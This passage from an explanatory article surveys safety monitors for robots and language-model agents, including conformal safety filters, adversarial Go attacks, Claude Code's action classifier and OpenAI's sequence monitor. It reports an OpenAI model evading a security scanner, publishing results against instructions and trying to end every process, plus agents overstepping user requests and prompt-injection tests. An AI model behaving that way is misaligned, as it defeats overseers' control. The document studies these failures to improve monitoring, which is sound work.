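where α₁ is the starting value of the working rate, usually equal to the target. In the example, the right-hand side is (0.8 + 0.05) / 0.05T = 17/T. After 100 steps, the observed rate may therefore differ from the target by 0.17, and after 1,000 steps by 0.017.

The proof needs no assumption about the data. The working rate can't fall below −λ, because the margin becomes infinite before the rate gets there, and no error can exceed an infinite margin. For a similar reason, the rate can't rise above 1 + λ. Since each error above the margin lowers the rate by a fixed amount, the number of such errors can't go far above the intended number. In the example, there can be at most five too many in 100 steps, an excess of 0.05. The 0.17 applies when the margin is wider than necessary.

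A larger step size makes the margin adapt faster but also fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès mostly used 0.005. With that step size and a target error rate of 0.1, the observed error rate is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the target after T time steps, which still allows a difference of 0.18 after 1,000 steps.

In a test on daily share prices, a fixed margin for predicted volatility failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive margin kept coverage close to its 90% target. The paper shows four shares for which the fixed margin clearly failed, but the adaptive margin worked for all 12 shares tested.

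The bound covers only the average over a run, so all the large errors could come in the two seconds before a crash. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than that of ordinary conformal prediction. Prediction error also doesn't measure harm. The robot can misjudge the position of a cloud without consequences, or predict its own position perfectly and still collide because its safety value is wrong.

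### A filter that reacts to prediction errors

Cao and Bansal built a latent safety filter around this adaptive margin. At every step, it compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one inferred from the new camera image. The distance between the two is the prediction error, and the adaptive method turns the recent errors into a radius q. The filter then searches for the lowest safety value near the next predicted state ẑ:

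pessimistic value = lowest V(z) for any z within a distance min(q, q_max) of ẑ

The filter applies its ordinary switching rule to the pessimistic value, which is the lowest safety value within a given radius of the predicted state. Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.4, and the value nearby falls by 0.2 per unit of distance. With a radius of 0.5, the pessimistic value is 0.3, and a filter with a threshold of 0.15 allows the action. With a radius of 2, the pessimistic value is 0, which is below the threshold, so the fallback takes over.

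The cap q_max keeps the search away from latent states that don't correspond to anything real. Cao and Bansal set it with ordinary conformal prediction on complete recorded runs. At the start of a run, when there are no recent errors, the filter uses the full cap and is most cautious.

On the slippery road, the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. The pessimistic safety value fell, and the filter steered the car away in time.

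The cap weakens the guarantee, because an error can now exceed the radius even when the adaptive margin is infinite. With the settings for the arm simulation described below, the theorem guarantees with at least 95% probability that at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 47% of the errors over 100 steps exceed the radius. With the settings for the real arm, the limit is 62%, with at least 75% probability. These limits are too loose to establish safety, so the evidence for the filter has to come from the experiments.

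#### A globe, a shelf and a vase

In the second simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a globe and put it on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted attempts, 1,286 of which failed. Cao and Bansal compared their filter with the original latent safety filter, UNISafe, ACoFi and no filter.

They first tested the filters under the same conditions as the training data, with an imperfect world model but no distribution shift. Their filter had the fewest failures and a comparable success rate. In one example, the original filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to be saved, whereas theirs intervened early enough for the arm to finish the task.

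They then created a mismatch between the world model and reality in two ways. In some runs, each prediction step covered twice or half the time it should have. In others, the camera images reached the world model two or four steps late. Their filter had the highest success rate under these shifts and far fewer failures than the original filter or ACoFi, but it left more attempts unfinished than before.

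UNISafe failed least often under these shifts, but it frequently stalled because disagreement kept crossing the threshold and triggering the fallback. This may have happened because the task involves more varied contact than the driving task. The design was too cautious at the shelf, although the same design had been too permissive on the slippery road.

Which filter is better depends on how much harm an unfinished attempt can do. Cao and Bansal argue that the damage from breaking a vase is permanent, while a robot that stops partway has broken nothing and can continue. That is reasonable for a robot working at a shelf, but a delivery robot that stalls in the middle of a road is still in danger.

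#### 480 runs with a tomato

In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and a miss counted as a failure. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded arm movements and let each of four filters override them. Half of the recorded throws had originally failed and half had succeeded, so the test could measure how many failures each filter prevented and how many it caused. They ran each filter on 20 replays of each type in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

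In familiar conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original filter and ACoFi rescued few, while UNISafe and the new filter both did well. UNISafe detected the jerk as an unfamiliar action. In the third condition, the images arrived ten steps (about 0.7 seconds) late, and the best of the three older filters rescued only half as many throws as the new one. Old images look normal, so they were unlikely to make the ensemble's predictions disagree.

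The new filter needed 40 milliseconds per step, and the others needed 17 to 18. That fits within the arm's 67-millisecond control cycle, but a robot that needs 50 decisions a second couldn't use the filter without faster hardware.

With 20 replays per condition, only large differences are informative. The tests also favor the new filter, because the timing changes and delayed images were chosen to produce prediction errors. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that this kind of filter is reactive. It can help only if prediction errors appear before the danger does. It could make the delivery robot more careful after a first slip on the ice, but it wouldn't help with an open manhole that the robot had no earlier sign of. It might also react to errors that don't matter, such as those caused by a flickering street lamp.

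### When the planner is still learning

A planner that learns on a real robot keeps trying new things, so its monitor faces a shift even if the room stays the same. Shithil and Liu set SEVI's thresholds once, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, and left them fixed while the planner learned. The table shows the average number of unsafe events during training and the final success rate:

| Monitor | Blocks | Nut | USB |
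|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 events, 67% | 450 events, 52% | 56 events, 71% |
| SQRL-style critic | 220 events, 75% | 358 events, 61% | 35 events, 68% |
| SEVI, risk only | 234 events, 77% | 360 events, 63% | 32 events, 66% |
| SEVI | 154 events, 81% | 310 events, 67% | 15 events, 83% |

All three monitors used the same recovery policy, so the differences in their results come from when each one triggered it. In the USB task, the uncertainty threshold more than halved unsafe events relative to the risk-only version. It helped least in the nut task, where the critic had also missed the most unsafe runs.

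The USB results are averages of only three training sessions per monitor, but they differ much more between monitors than between sessions. Each session lasted three hours, so even with SEVI an unsafe event occurred about every 12 minutes. That rate may be acceptable for a supervised task with a USB connector, but not for a robot among pedestrians.

### When the monitor changes what happens next

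Every intervention takes the robot off the path its planner would have followed. At the shelf, UNISafe's fallback often moved the arm into states that were also unfamiliar to the ensemble, which triggered another intervention. The planner had learned from 600 demonstrations of the task but had not been trained to continue after an interruption, which is one reason attempts remained unfinished.

The tomato test could not reveal this because its replays followed a fixed list of movements. The planner never had to respond to where the fallback had left the arm. A team that tests a monitor only on replays will probably underestimate how often it stalls.

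Interventions can also invalidate a conformal guarantee. Cao and Bansal's theorem assumes that new runs are exchangeable with those used to set the cap. If the filter adds recovery movements that the recorded runs lack, this assumption fails even when the filter works as intended. Recording the calibration runs with the filter on would reduce the problem, but changing the cap would change the interventions again.

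Ju and colleagues keep the monitor switched on while the planner learns, so that both gain experience with corrected actions. They also add a training penalty proportional to

average of ‖proposed action − corrected action‖²,

which teaches the planner to propose actions that need little correction. This keeps the robot closer to what the planner expects, but it also trains the planner on the monitor's judgement, with the risks described in the previous section.

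As the planner improves, failures become rare and the critic could lose its ability to recognize them. Ju and colleagues therefore store unsafe examples separately and draw four fifths of each training batch from them. This helps with the shortage of failures described earlier, but only for kinds of failure that have already happened.

### When an opponent chooses the situation

Random changes rarely expose a monitor's worst weakness, but an opponent can look for it. The best-known example is from the board game Go. Go programs search through possible moves and use a neural network to judge how good each position is, so the network plays a role similar to a value estimator's.

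*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The opponent did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games by steering them into positions where KataGo made serious blunders. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it.

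KataGo's main weakness involves groups of stones that form a ring. In Go, a player captures a group by surrounding it completely. KataGo often failed to detect that a ring-shaped group was about to be captured, a danger that amateurs easily learn to see. Such rings are rare in normal play, so the program's very high average strength did not reveal the problem.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training games. In the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an opponent looked for new attacks and KataGo then learned to resist them. Both defences worked well against known attacks. The researchers then trained new opponents against the defended programs:

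| Defence | New attack | Opponent's win rate | Positions KataGo searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Giving away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New kind of ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attacks | Long ring | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attacks | Ring with a small group inside | 42% | 65,536 |

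KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move. A longer search generally made it harder to beat, but it was still vulnerable at 65,536 positions per move. The attacks also took little computation compared with the defences. Training the opponent that gave away two stones took 6% as much computation as training KataGo, and training the one that built long rings took less than 5% as much as training the program it beat.

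The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Ring attacks beat this program too, so the original type of network wasn't the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself and may never explore the positions where its judgement fails.

To humans, the new rings look like slight variations on the old ones and are no harder to defend against. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule. If a team adds each discovered failure to its monitor's training data, the monitor could likewise learn to handle only those failures, and retesting it on them would not reveal the problem.

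Go favours the defender because its rules are exact and an opponent has a limited number of legal moves. But the attackers could also query KataGo's network as often as they liked. Passers-by can't do that with a delivery robot, and most of them aren't trying to cause an accident. The results are most relevant where somebody gains from a monitor's errors and can test many attempts against it.

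## Monitors for language-model agents

A monitor for a language-model agent has to judge text, code and commands, because the agent acts by writing. The agent reads a request, writes a command or a tool call, reads the result, and continues until it marks the task as finished. By contrast, a Go program chooses among at most a few hundred legal moves, and a simulator can roughly predict where a robot arm will go.

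Whether a command is harmful often depends on facts outside the command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Nothing was wrong with the command itself, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

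Outcomes are also hard to simulate. A few equations describe how a car moves, but predicting the effect of this deletion would require a model of the backups and of the colleagues who still need the branches. Harm may also come from a sequence of steps that are each harmless alone. Coding agents routinely read confidential files and publish files, but an agent that reads a confidential file and then publishes another file may leak what it read.

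Agents are easier to monitor than robots in one respect, which is that refusing a command is often a safe fallback because waiting usually does no harm. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can do harm, as can stopping the delivery robot halfway across the road.

### Scores for steps, actions and confidence

The usual value estimator for a language-model agent is a step verifier, or process reward model. It scores each step of an unfinished attempt by how likely the attempt is to succeed. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) argues that agents need such scores because a single verdict at the end of a long task gives too little guidance on individual steps. *WebOperator* (2025) builds its verifier for web browsing from a checklist. A language model writes the checklist for the task, then estimates after each action whether each item is done or in progress. The agent's score is the average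 over the items.

An action classifier serves as the risk estimator. It has to judge permission as well as consequences, because the same deletion can be a mistake in one session and what the user asked for in another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested guardrails on 24 pairs of cases that differed in authorization. Depending on the system, guardrails judged both cases correctly in 4 to 23 of the pairs.

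The cheapest uncertainty estimate is the agent's own confidence. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) defines confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens so far:

confidence = (1/L) × Σ ln P(token | everything before it)

where L is the number of tokens. Averaging can hide a single doubtful token. If a command has nine tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with a probability of 0.1, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.79 per token, even though the doubtful token may be the name of the folder to delete. Confidence also doesn't measure risk. An agent can write a disastrous command without hesitation if such commands are common in its training data.

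### Searching with a step verifier

In value-guided search, the agent proposes several possible next steps, a verifier scores them, and the agent continues from a promising one. The attempts form a tree, and the agent can return to an earlier branch point if a path leads nowhere. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes a version for agents with limited resources. The agent picks the next point to expand with a probability proportional to

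V^(1/r),

where V is the point's estimated value and r is the remaining share of the token budget or the tool-call budget, whichever is smaller. With values of 0.8 and 0.4 and a full budget, the agent expands the better point two times out of three. With a quarter of the budget left, it does so 16 times out of 17. The agent therefore explores widely at first and relies more and more on the verifier, including its errors, as the budget runs out.

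Search also requires that the agent can undo its steps or try them in a copy of the environment, which is easy when it is editing a program but impossible when it is sending an email.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested how much checking helps a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with hidden tests. A gate chose the steps where checking was likely to help. At those steps, the system sampled alternatives to the agent's next action, and a small verifier ranked them. Checking 3.43% of the steps raised the share of solved tasks from 75.47% to 77.20% and increased total cost by 9%. Uniform checking cost much more and brought no consistent gain.

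The improvement is about nine tasks in 500, so some of it may be due to chance. Uniform checking didn't help, perhaps because the agent's first action is already good enough at most steps, or because the verifier replaces about as many good actions as bad ones.

A verifier can also choose among finished attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one attempt at each SWE-bench task from each of three models. The models solved 76.1% of the tasks on average. The verifier's choices solved 78.2%, and a perfect verifier's would have solved 84.4%, so the verifier achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), giving web-research agents more computation for searching consistently improved their results on one benchmark, but giving them more for verifying helped little.

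None of these agent experiments shows harder search making results worse. That evidence comes from reasoning problems. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy on arithmetic problems and a number puzzle fell once the search went beyond a moderate size. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) compared ways of using a verifier on competition mathematics:

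| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One answer | 30.6% |
| 64 answers, choice weighted by verifier score | 42.4% |
| 64 answers, most common answer wins | 44.6% |
| Search guided by the verifier at every step | 51.8% |

Weighting finished answers by the verifier's scores did slightly worse than counting votes alone, but using the same verifier to guide intermediate steps helped considerably. How the planner uses a score can therefore matter as much as how accurate the score is. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) likewise found that sampling-based methods were more stable than those that aggressively maximize a noisy score.

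### The action classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. It originally asked the user to approve each command or file change, and users approved 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscriptions in August 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

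The system automatically allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading or searching files, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. It sends shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder to the classifier, a language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same action before deciding.

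The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removed the output because it may contain planted instructions. But this also prevents the classifier from checking where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

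#### Measured error rates

Three groups have tested the classifier, on very different cases. Anthropic published its first results along with the design and further results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which also reports a test with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation.

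| Test set | Measured by | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Anthropic | Not published | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Anthropic | 17% | Not applicable |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| 160 checked actions after ambiguous requests | Ji and colleagues | 70.3% | 31.9% |
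| 1,053 dangerous commands shown to paid testers | Anthropic and a research vendor | 11% | Not published |
| Synthetic attacks, number not published | Anthropic and Apollo Research | 7% | Not published |

The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to ordinary use, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding the second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

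When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, control passes to the user. With a miss rate of 17%, the earlier formula for retries gives a 43% chance that at least one of three harmful proposals gets through. That formula requires the misses to be independent, which they probably aren't, since the classifier judges all three proposals against the same user messages.

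Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose scope or risk was not. The agents responded with 253 actions that changed something, and 93 of these never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project folder. The miss rate was 81% with those edits included. Ji and colleagues stress that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made the requests difficult. They ran the test in April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

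#### Compared with human review

Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. The 1,053 testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring, each worked on a coding task in which one approval request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. They refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

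The testers would have added little to the classifier. They caught six of the 116 commands that it allowed, so requiring both to approve would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. People working on their own projects may be more careful than the testers, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

Among flagged sessions from real use, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

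In the test with Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Without a new false alarm rate, nobody outside the company can tell how many more harmless actions the updated classifier blocks.

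Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that plant instructions in material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test provides little evidence about the monitor's effect. It provides more evidence about the automatic review in Codex, the programming agent of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, 19% of attempts succeeded without the review and 5.8% with it. OpenAI has since released a new version of the review.

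### Monitoring whole sequences at OpenAI

A monitor that checks only the next action can miss where a series of actions is heading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internal model that works alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was supposed to solve a problem but tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it found a way round the scanner. In another case, it was told to post its results only to an internal channel but spent an hour finding a way to publish them on a public website. Earlier models had given up at that point.

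OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines the entire sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.

Claude Code's classifier also receives the earlier tool calls, but it decides whether the user authorized one proposed action, whereas OpenAI's monitor looks for the outcome the actions are leading to. OpenAI's approach is suited to detecting harm that builds up over many steps, although some of those steps may have to happen before there is a pattern to detect. Pausing the agent can prevent the next step, but it can't retract a file the agent has already published.

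OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end, which had no effect only because the system timed out.

OpenAI has not published a miss rate, a false alarm rate or the number of test cases. The model doesn't always behave the same way in a replay, which makes before-and-after comparisons less certain. The situations were also known failures, so, as with the defended Go programs, success on them is only weak evidence of success on new ones.

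### Stopping a run after one low score

A monitor that receives a score after every step needs a rule for when to stop the agent. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple rule, the CRC Monitor, which raises an alarm at the first step whose safety score falls below a fixed threshold λ. CRC stands for conformal risk control, a method related to conformal prediction that limits the average rate of a chosen error.

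To find the threshold, the designers collect runs with known outcomes. For n safe runs, they choose the highest λ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × (share of safe runs with an alarm) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the acceptable false alarm rate. With 99 safe runs and a limit of 20%, the threshold may trigger an alarm in at most 19 of them, because (19 + 1)/100 = 0.2. In practice, the designers note the lowest score in each run, sort these 99 numbers and set the threshold at the 20th lowest. A limit of 0.4% would require at least 249 safe runs.

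The false alarm rate for new safe runs then stays within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, provided the new runs come from the same distribution as the old ones. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets, but it uses a lower threshold and detects fewer unsafe runs. Designers can instead limit the miss rate by calibrating on unsafe runs, though this may produce a high false alarm rate.

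The limit applies to a whole run, whereas Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate applies to a single tool call. If false alarms were independent, a session with 200 such calls would have a 55% chance of at least one.

#### Results

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on solutions to mathematics problems and on conversations in which people tried to elicit harmful replies. They compared it with e-valuator, which uses the whole history of scores to judge whether a run looks more like a failure than a success. The paper shows the detection rates only in charts. The summary *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* gives approximate values for a false alarm limit of 20%:

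| Test | Detected by CRC Monitor | Detected by e-valuator | Average point of alarm, CRC Monitor | Average point of alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% of the run | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful replies, FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations, Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

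The simple rule matched the more complicated one on three tests but missed far more on the fourth. The earlier alarms on the fourth test are less impressive than they look, because the average covers only the conversations each monitor caught. The verifier for FineHarm was trained on similar data, while the verifier for the red-teaming conversations was a general safety classifier.

Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the mathematics verifier with the model's own confidence, measured by the probability of the least probable token in each step. This score takes almost no compute, but at a false alarm limit of about 30% it detected only about half of wrong solutions, while the verifier detected over 90%.

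None of these tests involved an agent using tools. Agents' runs vary greatly in length, and every extra step is another chance for a harmless dip in the score to trigger a false alarm. Suppose a threshold gives false alarms in 20% of 20-step runs and the steps are independent. In 200-step runs, the rate would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%. Designers would therefore have to calibrate the threshold on runs about as long as the agent's own.

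### SafeBranch

A monitor can also produce lessons for the planner. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) does this for a vision-language model that controls a simulated household robot. The robot might, for example, touch an electrical outlet with wet hands or leave the stove on after cooking.

The simulator keeps a list of facts, such as whether the robot's hands are wet. Before each action, the system checks the proposal against safety rules written in terms of these facts. When the task is complete, it checks for remaining hazards. If either check finds a violation, the method continues as follows:

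1. A second model, GPT-4o, identifies the step that caused the violation and writes a short piece of advice.
2. The simulator returns to that step.
3. The robot's model proposes a safer action with the help of the advice.
4. The system removes the advice and stores the unsafe and the safe action as a pair.

After filtering the pairs, Lee and colleagues trained the model to raise the probability of the safe action relative to the unsafe one. Both actions in a pair belong to the same situation, so the comparison identifies the decision that mattered. The trained robot operates without a monitor.

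The robot safely completed nine of 32 test tasks (28%), up from one (3%), but its total completions, safe or not, fell from 21 to 19. Lee and colleagues also used these 32 tasks to choose which version of the trained model to report, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. On 138 further tasks with unfamiliar target objects, safe completion rose from 5% to 47%. Imitating the safe actions alone reached 43% on these tasks, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the pairing.

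Lee and colleagues also tried two run-time checks that required no training. When the model reviewed its own proposals, it completed 7% of the test tasks safely. When it looked ahead at possible consequences, it completed none safely. These checks had to work without the simulator's list of facts. A robot in a real kitchen would also lack that list, so it would have to infer from camera images whether its hands were wet, and it couldn't undo touching the outlet.

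Some hazards are easier to monitor in software agents. Claude Code's classifier now receives a record of unsaved changes before a command that could discard them, and this record is as exact as data from a simulator. But no such record shows whether the user would have agreed to the command.

### Which robotics findings carry over

Researchers have tested some of the robotics findings directly on agents, including the difference between ranking runs well and raising useful alarms. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), work on a system called PrefixGuard showed on four agent benchmarks that a monitor can rank runs well and still give poor first alerts when few false alarms are acceptable.

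Thresholds also fail to transfer between conditions, as they did for robots. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applied conformal risk control to agents' tool calls. When a threshold set under one condition was used under another, it let through violations in 4.8% of cases on average, which exceeded the limit, and in 60% at worst. Calibrating separately for each field of a tool call kept violations within the limit, but when the score carried almost no information, this required intervening unnecessarily in 84% of cases.

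The evidence on searching against a verifier is less direct. It includes the reasoning experiments and *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studied robot models that follow written instructions. In one example, as the number of candidates grew from 5 to 50, the verifier's score for the chosen action kept rising while the action's true score fell. Published results for coding agents so far show small gains or none, though it is reasonable to expect the same pattern in them.

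Applying the other findings to language-model agents is still extrapolation. None of these agent studies tests whether disagreement within an ensemble reveals unfamiliar situations, or whether a monitor can guarantee that a working fallback exists before every action, and none computes a safety value. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be an estimate of whether it can still undo what it has done. Claude Code uses written rules against irreversible actions, such as deleting stored data in bulk, and relies on the classifier to recognise them.
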